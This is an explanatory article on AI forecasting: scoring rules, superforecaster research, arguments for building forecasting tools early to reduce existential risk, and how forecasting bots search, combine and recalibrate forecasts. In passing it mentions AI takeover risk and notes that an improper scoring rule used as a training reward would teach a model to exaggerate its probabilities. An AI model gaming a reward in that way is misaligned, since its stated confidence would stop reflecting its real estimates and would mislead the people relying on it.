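# AI Forecasting and Decision Support as a Deliberately Developed Capability

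## How forecasts are made and scored

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate the probability of future events, such as a candidate winning an election, a ceasefire holding, or a company shipping a product by a given date. Today it mostly uses large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers, companies and funders pursue it as a goal in its own right, alongside the related goal of building tools that help people make decisions. Most of the methods, and nearly all the performance measures, come from an older field that studied human forecasters.

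Time-series forecasting extends past numbers, such as monthly unemployment, into the future. Judgmental forecasting estimates the probabilities of events when a statistical model cannot do so alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes its most common form as a yes-or-no question whose answer nobody knows yet but everyone will know later. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, an important question for which there is no usable series of past data.

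To be scored, a forecast needs a deadline and a numerical probability. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so a commentator who talks that way can hardly ever be wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening before 31 December leaves a record that others can check.

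### The superforecasters

Modern evidence on who forecasts well comes largely from the US intelligence community. In 2010 its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), invited proposals for a programme on forecasting by expert judgment. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), analysts often had to forecast significant events from limited quantitative data. Five research groups then competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015, with tens of thousands of forecasters and about 500 questions.

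The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited volunteers online and assigned them at random to different working conditions, so it was also an experiment. Tetlock and colleagues credit probability training with an improvement of about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets with roughly another 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35% over a plain average. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people, among other things, to start from a reference class (how often do events like this happen?) and to average several estimates.

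For example, on 1 September 2011 the organisers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without such a confrontation. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

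After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

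People often make the stronger claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who could read classified material. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) treats this separately from the claim that top forecasting teams beat large crowds and simple statistical rules, which it accepts. The stronger claim has less support. Tetlock has put the project 25% to 30% ahead of a prediction market inside the intelligence community, but that figure compares two pools of forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

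### Two scores and a short proof

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard way to score probability forecasts. He worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by giving the forecast that would score best under their employer's marking scheme instead of the one they believed. The Brier score, in the form most AI researchers use, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

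The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, though some authors flip the sign. With natural logarithms, the same 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the forecaster had said 99% and the event did not happen, the Brier score would worsen from 0.64 to 0.98, while the log score would fall from −1.61 to −4.61. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of negative infinity.

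Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q.

Expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The squared term is smallest, at zero, when q = p. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80%, 0.20 if they report 100% and 0.25 if they report 50%.

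Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome rather than its square. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%, as does anyone who thinks the event is even slightly more likely than not. Developers can also use a score as the reward when they train a model to forecast, and a rule with this flaw would train the model to exaggerate.

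Brier scores are reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, counting both "yes" and "no" doubles the score, so the worst result is 2 instead of 1. The Good Judgment Project used this 0-to-2 scale, while ForecastBench uses a 0-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-2 scale, the project's trained teams averaged 1.44 on the China Sea question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone.

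### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. Discrimination, which many papers call resolution, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Here are three invented forecasters on the same ten questions, five of which turn out "yes".

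| Question | Happened? | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | yes | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | no | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
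| Mean log score | | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.511 |

Anna always forecasts the base rate, the share of such events that happen, which here is 50%. She is perfectly calibrated because half of the events occur, but her forecasts are useless for predicting which ones. Boris is also perfectly calibrated, since four of his five 80% events and one of his five 20% events happen, and he distinguishes fairly well between events that will happen and events that won't. Clara makes that distinction flawlessly, but her forecasts are far too cautious, since everything she puts at 60% happens.

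Mellers and colleagues show that the Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for how variable the events are. That last term is 0.25 for all three forecasters here. Anna's score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, Boris's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and Clara's is 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16.

Boris and Clara therefore tie, but for different reasons, and Clara's fault looks easier to repair. Someone who noticed that her forecasts were too timid could move them towards 0 and 100%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this does not change their discrimination as long as the forecasts stay in the same order. Boris put questions 5 and 6 in the wrong order, which no such adjustment could correct. The log score, however, puts Boris slightly ahead. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that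 such disagreement between scores is unavoidable, because proper rules all rank the true probabilities first but can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

The base rate can differ from 50%. In the example in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

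### Why a score needs a rival, and many questions

Whether a Brier score of 0.16 is good depends on the questions. A forecaster who predicts sunrises will score close to zero. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same objection to any claim that a system gets "85% of questions right". Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, scored a simple statistical model on 384 Champions League matches. The model's forecasts of home wins and of draws had the same mean Brier score, 0.1849. That score was 25% better than always stating the base rate for home wins, but only 1.4% better for draws, which are rarer and much harder to pick out.

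A forecaster's expected Brier score on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the event's true probability, p, plus p(1 − p), which depends only on the question. Even someone who knew every true probability would therefore average 0.1675 in the simulated contest of *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), where those probabilities were spread evenly from 5% to 95%. When two people answer the same questions, the p(1 − p) terms cancel, so the expected gap between their scores depends only on their errors. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) compares this to golf, where the low score wins and all the players face the same course.

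Scores also depend on when forecasts are made. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 (doubled scale) in the first week and 0.07 in the last, when much of the uncertainty had gone. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also choose easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses peer scores, which compare forecasters on the same questions, and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty.

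Even a fair comparison needs many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a bound on the effect of chance. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, then over N questions chance moves the gap between their average Brier scores by a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With a typical difference of 0.1 and 100 questions, the bound is 0.01, so the gap should exceed about 0.02, or two standard deviations, before anyone rules out luck. With 50 questions, the gap should exceed about 0.028.

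Real differences in skill are often smaller than that. If one forecaster's probabilities typically miss the true ones by 5 percentage points and another's miss by 10, the expected gap in their Brier scores is only 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075. If their errors are unrelated and the questions are near toss-ups, the standard deviation of the gap over fifty questions is about 0.016, roughly twice the expected gap. The better forecaster would therefore get the better score in about two out of three sets of fifty questions. It would take about 900 questions for the expected gap to reach two standard deviations.

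The more entrants a contest has, the more likely it is that one of them will do well by luck. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes situations in which being closer to the true probability lowers a forecaster's chance of a top place. The proof above concerns the expected score, but a prize for coming first can reward entrants who exaggerate, because they usually do badly but occasionally score far higher than honest forecasters. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and AI systems, has about fifty questions. A system from the start-up Preseen came third in spring 2026 and was around fortieth partway through the summer contest.

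The first superforecasters had earned the title on at most 85 questions, and some of the experts the project consulted expected their accuracy to fall back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that in year two, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports high accuracy two years in a row. This is strong evidence of skill, although the project had also given these people an honorific title and excellent teammates, which may have raised their scores enough to hide some decline. Individual records do show a little decline, but far less than if the results had been luck alone. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and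 the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

### Machines that forecast, and what a forecast is for

A language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, including questions about probabilities. Its training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and a model without access to newer material forecasts from outdated information. Researchers can ask a model about events that happened after its cutoff and score the answers at once. Karger and colleagues caution that published cutoffs are often estimates and that later stages of training may add newer facts. Few serious systems rely on the model alone. Developers add a scaffold, a program that makes the model search for news, split up the question, forecast several times and combine the results. Astral Codex Ten asked one such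 system, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of common colds in the US would halve by 2040, the hope behind a new philanthropic project. The system gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can score them before 2040.

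The 7% is a forecast. Strategic analysis examines what the outcome depends on and what people could do about it. In this case, more than 200 viruses cause colds, a product would have to pass large trials, and healthy people would have to bother using a nasal spray. Decision support helps a particular person choose, such as a donor deciding whether to give. The donor needs to know how much halving colds would be worth and what else the money could do. They also need conditional forecasts of the chance of success with and without the gift. A 7% chance could justify a large donation if the money created most of that chance, but no donation if the project would go ahead regardless. Brier scores measure only forecasting, so a system with an excellent record on them can still overlook the option the donor should have taken.

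## The argument for developing forecasting tools early

General language models become better forecasters as they become better at most other things, so anyone who wants good forecasting tools could simply wait for them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue against waiting. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation, and for readers worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Their argument has three premises:

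1. Some AI applications reduce the risks that AI progress creates.
2. Dedicated work can bring those applications forward, typically by months.
3. When AI progress is fast, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the danger or after it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's first premise covers forecasting, tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools aimed at one particular danger, such as systems that detect new pathogens. They hope forecasting systems will warn people about new technologies and their strategic consequences. If a system had a long enough track record for both sides of a dispute to trust it, it might also bring their expectations closer together.

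They are fairly modest about the second premise. They expect the market to supply most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and find it hard to imagine bringing an important one forward by decades. Deliberate effort may bring a profitable or fashionable product forward by a few weeks or months. For something that few customers will pay for, the gain could be many months or even years. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is imperfect, since nobody could have made a COVID-19 vaccine before the disease existed, but it does show how long a usable technology can go without becoming a product.

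### Why better forecasts might reduce risk

Forecasts protect people only if someone acts on them. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden tries to show how better forecasts could lead to safer decisions. "Epistemics" here means roughly how a society finds things out and comes to believe them. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful people want AI to take over but many underestimate the chance that it will. He writes that his own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about this risk.

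Finnveden would therefore like AI to improve at "understanding" (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) relative to "building" (coding, AI research, biology, robotics). New technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding might help people avoid both. He thinks developers can favour understanding over building because the work differs. An engineer usually gets quick feedback from experiments and can often rely on precise mathematics, while a policy analyst has to combine messy information from many fields and correct for political bias. He suspects this shift would be good, but says he isn't confident.

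He also gives a reason for starting early that doesn't depend on any race. People tend to assume that a truth-seeking method will support what they already believe, so they may be happy to invest in one before they see its results. Once the results contradict their beliefs, they may oppose it.

The weak point is that Finnveden also attributes much of today's false belief to political pressure and self-interest, which more accurate forecasts would not remove. A forecast can inform a minister who doesn't know that a policy has a 20% chance of working, but it is less likely to help one who would rather not know. If most serious mistakes come from not wanting to know, the first premise is much weaker for forecasting than it looks.

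### A three-month head start

An invented timeline illustrates the third premise. An AI capability that makes it much easier to design a dangerous virus is due in month 12. A forecasting tool that would have given governments enough warning to prepare is due in month 14. A dedicated project could bring the tool forward by three months, to month 11.

| Case | Tool ready | Tool in use | Danger arrives | Result |
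|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | month 14 | month 14 | month 12 | two months too late |
| Project saves three months | month 11 | month 11 | month 12 | one month early |
| Same, but governments take two months to adopt the tool | month 11 | month 13 | month 12 | one month too late |
| Same, with instant adoption, but the project also brings the danger forward by two months | month 11 | month 11 | month 10 | one month too late |

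More generally, let the project save s months, let adoption take L months, and let the danger arrive x months sooner because of the project. The tool is in use first only if

14 − s + L < 12 − x, or s > 2 + L + x.

With three months saved, the adoption delay and the unwanted acceleration must together come to less than one month. That isn't much.

Even then, changing the order may achieve nothing. People have to believe the tool's warning, and one month has to be long enough to act on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a version of this point in a footnote, saying that a capability must come early enough for others to build the systems that depend on it. The first months of exposure also have to matter. If the danger will last for decades and does its harm slowly, two unprotected months at the start matter little. But if a government decides in month 12 whether to sign a treaty, and can't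 easily reverse the decision, a forecast in month 14 comes too late to inform it.

Nobody knows the actual dates. Suppose the tool, without extra effort, is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it. Developing it three months sooner then changes which comes first in only one case out of eight (three months out of twenty-four). In the other cases, people get a longer warning or a shorter period of exposure, which may still be worth funding. But work funded in the hope of changing the order will usually fail to change it.

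### Four ways to bring the date forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt identify four inputs that a developer can direct at one application. They exclude learning algorithms and, mostly, model architectures, because improvements to those help nearly every application.

For forecasting, the most natural one is data and evaluation. A developer needs questions with known answers and information that reliably predates those answers. In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob suggests collecting time-stamped records of obscure events, such as developments in a small city, because famous events are too closely connected to everything else a model has read. AI systems can also write the questions and grade them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 training questions this way. A good benchmark also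 helps, because developers like to beat benchmarks and a model can learn automatically from anything a program can score.

Scaffolds and further training are the quickest way to improve forecasting tools. Vaintrob cites a 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning could improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its original training. The next general model may erase this advantage, but she thinks even a lead that lasts only until then could be valuable if something important happens in the meantime.

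The allocation of computing power matters more as AI systems take over AI research, because once they do much of the work, a company can change its research priorities by moving computing power between projects. Finnveden can imagine the leading AI companies either continually improving their models as forecasters and strategic analysts or using them almost entirely for technical research. He suggests starting forecasting projects inside those companies because they have the best models and because their decisions are the ones he most wants to be well informed.

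The remaining lever, barriers to adoption, directly affects L in the formula above. Vaintrob raises this concern several times and expects people to wish they had started earlier on slow-moving institutions. An official may need privacy guarantees that an ordinary product lacks. According to Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a tool has to benefit the organisation, and someone inside also has to find it worth risking their reputation to introduce it. Trust also takes time to earn, because a live track record on one-year questions takes at least a year to build, however fast the models improve.

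Human forecasting tournaments have produced good forecasts for years, but they haven't changed how most institutions make decisions. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily, partly because people already measure AI performance with numbers, and partly because AI systems will eventually have many other advantages over human experts.

### Will the tools arrive anyway?

General AI progress may make deliberate work on forecasting tools unnecessary. Even the *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that sought to fund AI forecasting, suggests that leading models might forecast as well as superforecasters before 2030 without any special training or design. Start-ups such as FutureSearch and Preseen are also building forecasting systems, so a donor may pay for something that investors would have funded.

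Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, concede that markets and better models may well outweigh the effect of early work in the long run. They think early work can still be worthwhile if the temporary lead it creates comes at a crucial time, or if that lead compounds, for example because better tools help researchers build the next ones sooner. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first requires luck or foresight about when the crucial time will be, because a lead gained in 2025 won't help with a decision in 2027 unless somebody keeps renewing it.

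The objection is strongest against scaffolds and model-specific training. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost, but Anthropic had released a newer Opus model before the paper came out. The cost saving may last longer than the lead in accuracy. Finnveden's advice follows from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He recommends work that becomes more useful as computing power grows, and would leave to industry whatever it already has strong reasons to do.

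Automatic question-writing passes that test. Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of questions loses value once newer models have learned the answers, but their method can generate new questions from fresh news. Another candidate is training models on text in chronological order, so that researchers can test them on past events their training hasn't reached. Finnveden wants small trials of this soon, because a company has to commit to it before a large training run begins and won't if it might make the model worse.

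80,000 Hours expects financial traders to pay for good forecasts, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things. It is less clear, for example, who would pay to know whether the inspection clause of an arms treaty will hold. So the case for dedicated work seems fairly good for tackling neglected questions, building lasting data and getting tools adopted, but poor for making a general forecaster slightly more accurate.

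### Does better forecasting speed up AI itself?

Some people have the opposite worry, that the work will also advance AI beyond forecasting. Benchmarks and training data made for forecasting could improve models at other tasks, and successful products could attract more investment into AI. 80,000 Hours adds that a system excellent at forecasting might also become dangerously good at planning, since planning requires predicting the results of actions.

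Chandak and colleagues found that training models on news forecasting questions also improved their calibration on unrelated benchmarks. This looks like one of the safer kinds of spillover, because a model is easier to rely on when its confidence matches its accuracy. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays past prediction-market events to test models that can use research tools, is more concerning because the records of what the models did can then serve as training data for agents.

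Forecasts of AI experiments are the most direct route. Researchers can think of far more experiments than they can run, so *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) proposed using models to pick the promising ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's accuracy at choosing the better of two research ideas from 20% to 77%. Random guessing would get 50%, so part of the gain probably came from the model learning to answer properly at all.

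In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions improve the research itself. A language model estimated how much each proposed change would improve a small AI model, and the researchers' system used the estimates to choose 24 experiments over several rounds. When the predictor had records of earlier experiments from the same setting, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger on average than when it started without records. With records from other settings, it was 11.6% larger. These figures measure the value of the records. They show that predicting experiments well helps AI research, which makes Finnveden's distinction between understanding and building less clear. But the predictor had no special training on elections or wars, so the results don't show that a better geopolitical forecaster would also help AI research.

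Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that some applications are too peripheral to affect the pace of AI much. They give negotiation tools as an example but don't say whether forecasting is another. For applications that do speed up AI, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against any benefit of slower AI progress. In the timeline, if a project makes all AI progress one month faster, on top of the three months it saves for the tool, the tool arrives in month 10 and the danger in month 11. The tool still arrives first, but legislators and safety researchers have one month less before the danger arrives.

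Coefficient Giving considered the problem before inviting proposals, and named both useful training data and the pull of benchmarks as possible causes. It still judged the net effect more likely to be positive, for these reasons:

- its funding was modest;
- the projects would concern applications, with no attempt at fundamental improvements to models;
- the work would help models extract, structure and express knowledge accurately, which should make them more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful;
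- it had drawn the scope so as not to encourage agentic or deceptive abilities.

The modest funding eases concerns about hype much more than concerns about data, because even a cheap dataset can be useful to every AI company once it is public, and Chandak and colleagues released their models, code and data. The line between applications and models is also less clear than it sounds, since the request invited work on generating questions to train AI forecasters. A good forecaster in 2026 also needs agentic abilities, because it has to search, judge sources and decide what to look up next. *Do Your Own Research* trains those skills. The point about calibration is the strongest, and the results of Chandak and colleagues support it.

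Probably the most important consideration, which 80,000 Hours states explicitly, is that AI companies already spend billions on making their models more capable, so a few forecasting projects can add very little. This is plausible, though it is in a little tension with the hope that the same small projects will noticeably advance forecasting. Both can be true if forecasting is neglected enough and its methods don't do much to improve AI capabilities in general. The second condition plainly fails for systems that predict the results of AI experiments, but a funder worried about accelerating AI could decline to pay for those. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in favour of their approach that speeding something up doesn't require consensus, but that also means one overconfident funder can do it when everyone else thinks it unwise.

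## How an AI system turns a question into a probability

On 1 December 2026, someone asks a forecasting system whether the new metro line in Norhaven will open to the public before 1 March 2027. Norhaven and all its numbers are fictional, but real systems go through the same steps. One of the most accurate systems on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi, uses most of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

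### Reading and splitting the question

Forecasting questions come with resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes. In this case, paying passengers must be able to use every station on the line. A ceremonial ride for the mayor wouldn't count, and neither would opening half the line. A system that misses these criteria will estimate the probability of the wrong event.

The model then splits the question into smaller ones that it can look up:

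- Has the safety regulator certified the line?
- What opening date has the transport authority announced?
- Which stations are unfinished?
- How often do new metro lines open on time?

### Searching and filtering

The simplest scaffolds write all their search queries at once, then forecast from the results. Berman's *One Shot Is Not Enough* shows the weakness of this method with a question about whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases between late February and 1 May 2026. A good forecaster would find the Court's official lists, work backwards year by year, and find a fairly predictable seasonal pattern, which would suggest a probability of perhaps 10% to 15%. Berman's bot couldn't do this because it had to choose every query before seeing any results.

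In agentic search, the model reads each result before deciding what to look up next. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared this with choosing queries in advance, using a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On past questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 without search, 0.117 with queries chosen in advance and 0.114 with agentic search. Search helped much more in a live test on 64 prediction-market questions, where the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The choice of search provider seems to matter less. Metaculus (2026), reviewing its own research, reports that no provider had a consistent advantage over three seasons.

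The Norhaven system finds 60 pages and keeps the 15 that are relevant and recent. Six of those repeat the same press release, so it has ten separate sources. They show that the regulator certified the line in November, that the authority plans to open it on 1 February, and that the drivers' union is threatening to strike. This amount of reading is realistic. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), each forecast involves dozens of searches and costs about $1 with a leading model.

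GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament, searches in several ways, according to its maker's description in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. It gets news from AskNews, runs two Perplexity research models and uses GPT-5's web search. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and has a model read them. It then forecasts several times and combines the results.

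### From a base rate to a forecast

The system finds 20 earlier metro lines that had an official opening date two months away. Thirteen of them opened within three months, which gives a base rate of 65%. Twelve of the 20 already had their safety certificate at this stage, and ten of those twelve opened within three months. Norhaven has its certificate, so a better starting point is 10/12, or 83%. But twelve lines is a small sample, so the true frequency could plausibly be 60% or 95%.

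The model then describes how each outcome might come about. Metaculus runs its own bots as plain models and prompts them to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. For Norhaven, "if nothing changes" is ambiguous, since the line is closed today but will open if the current plan holds. In the "yes" scenario, the opening slips by two weeks and still meets the deadline. In the "no" scenario, a strike interrupts the final trial runs and the authority postpones the opening until April. The model lowers its forecast from 83% to 80% because of the risk that the union will strike.

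*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared making that last adjustment by judgment with calculating it. In the first method, the model wrote a new probability after each search. In the second, a model rated how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula based on Bayes' rule turned the ratings into a probability. On 80 questions, the first method did better, with a Brier score of 0.088 compared with about 0.117 for the best version of the formula. The formula needs good ratings, and the model's apparently weren't good enough.

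Murphy also recorded how the forecasts changed as the model worked. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one run, the model's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after it reasoned that attempts to rename places usually fail. The forecast rose to 65% when the model found that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. Several more searches didn't change the forecast. Then, as it submitted its answer, the model factored in that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28%. WorldAtlas didn't display the name before the deadline.

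### Combining several runs

The other four runs on that question missed the point about the map images, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%. Because single runs vary this much, most systems forecast each question several times. Suppose five runs on the Norhaven question give 55%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 92%, and the run that gave 55% never found the safety certificate. The mean is 80% and the median is 85%. Some systems average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the probability, which gives about 83%. The Norhaven system uses the mean.

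Averaging improves the Brier score by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance:

average score of the members = score of the mean forecast + variance of the members' forecasts

If the line opens in time, the five forecasts have an average score of 0.057, and their mean forecast has a score of 0.040. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.657 and 0.640. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.017 either way, which is the variance of the five forecasts. Since all five are for the same outcome, they differ only when their errors differ. If all five forecasts were 80%, averaging them would not improve the score.

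The gain is also relative to the average member, and the best member may still beat the mean forecast. On the WorldAtlas question, the average run scored about 0.36 and the mean forecast scored 0.325. The run that found the map images scored 0.078, but nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust.

Adding members soon helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. In a simple model where members' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging K members multiplies the expected squared error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. With a correlation of 0.6, five members reduce the error by 32%, while an unlimited number would reduce it by only 40%. Similarly, Alur and colleagues found that their score improved sharply between one run and five, but only modestly between five and fifteen. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs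 scored 0.1140. The median did about as well as the mean.

Repeated runs of one model share its training and many of its blind spots, so some bot makers mix models from different companies. The open-source nostreambot, written by Jan Flatley-Feldman, takes the median of several leading models' forecasts. According to Metaculus, it includes xAI's model Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others. Its code documentation, *metaculus bot*, describes a tool that measures the correlations between models and searches for good combinations. Different models can still share a misunderstanding. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one entrant reports that every supposedly independent forecaster in the bot made the same silly assumption about the resolution criteria.

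Members also have to be reasonably accurate. When Metaculus combined forecasts from the bots in its spring 2026 tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots performed about equally well, and all beat the top bot alone. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

A more ambitious approach is to have another model read all the arguments and settle the disagreements. Alur and colleagues found that such a supervisor scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean, because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. Its score improved to 0.1125 when it could run new searches and the system accepted its changes only if it was highly confident in them. Murphy tried a similar supervisor and did worse than with a simple mean, so the benefit may depend on the system or the questions.

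### Recalibrating and capping the forecast

The combined forecast may still be too timid or too bold. Platt scaling is a common correction:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. Developers usually estimate a and b from earlier forecasts whose outcomes they know. The number a shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no", which helps if a system's probabilities are too high on average. The number b moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it.

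Suppose a = 0 and b = 1.3. The logit of 80% is 1.386, and multiplying it by 1.3 gives 1.802, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. This kind of correction suits a system that is too cautious, which might forecast only 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. Alur and colleagues found that language models are often too cautious, and they suspect the cause is the training that makes them helpful and careful.

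An overconfident system needs b below 1. If only 89% of the events it gives a 95% chance happen, b = 0.7 corrects this by turning 95% into 89%. Neither correction affects discrimination, because the forecasts stay in the same order.

The measured benefits vary. Alur and colleagues took a fixed value of b = √3 (about 1.73) from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the correction to their own test, and it improved their score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they estimated the correction from a different collection of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104. Using √3 would also raise the Norhaven forecast to 92%, which is a large change from a formula that uses no information about metros. Metaculus found an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions when it recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. Murphy saw small gains with the model Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall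 gain with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Bot makers disagree about this step too, and several tried pushing forecasts towards the extremes but gave it up. One blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. A correction with b above 1 would make such a model's forecasts worse, so developers need to recheck the correction whenever they change the underlying model.

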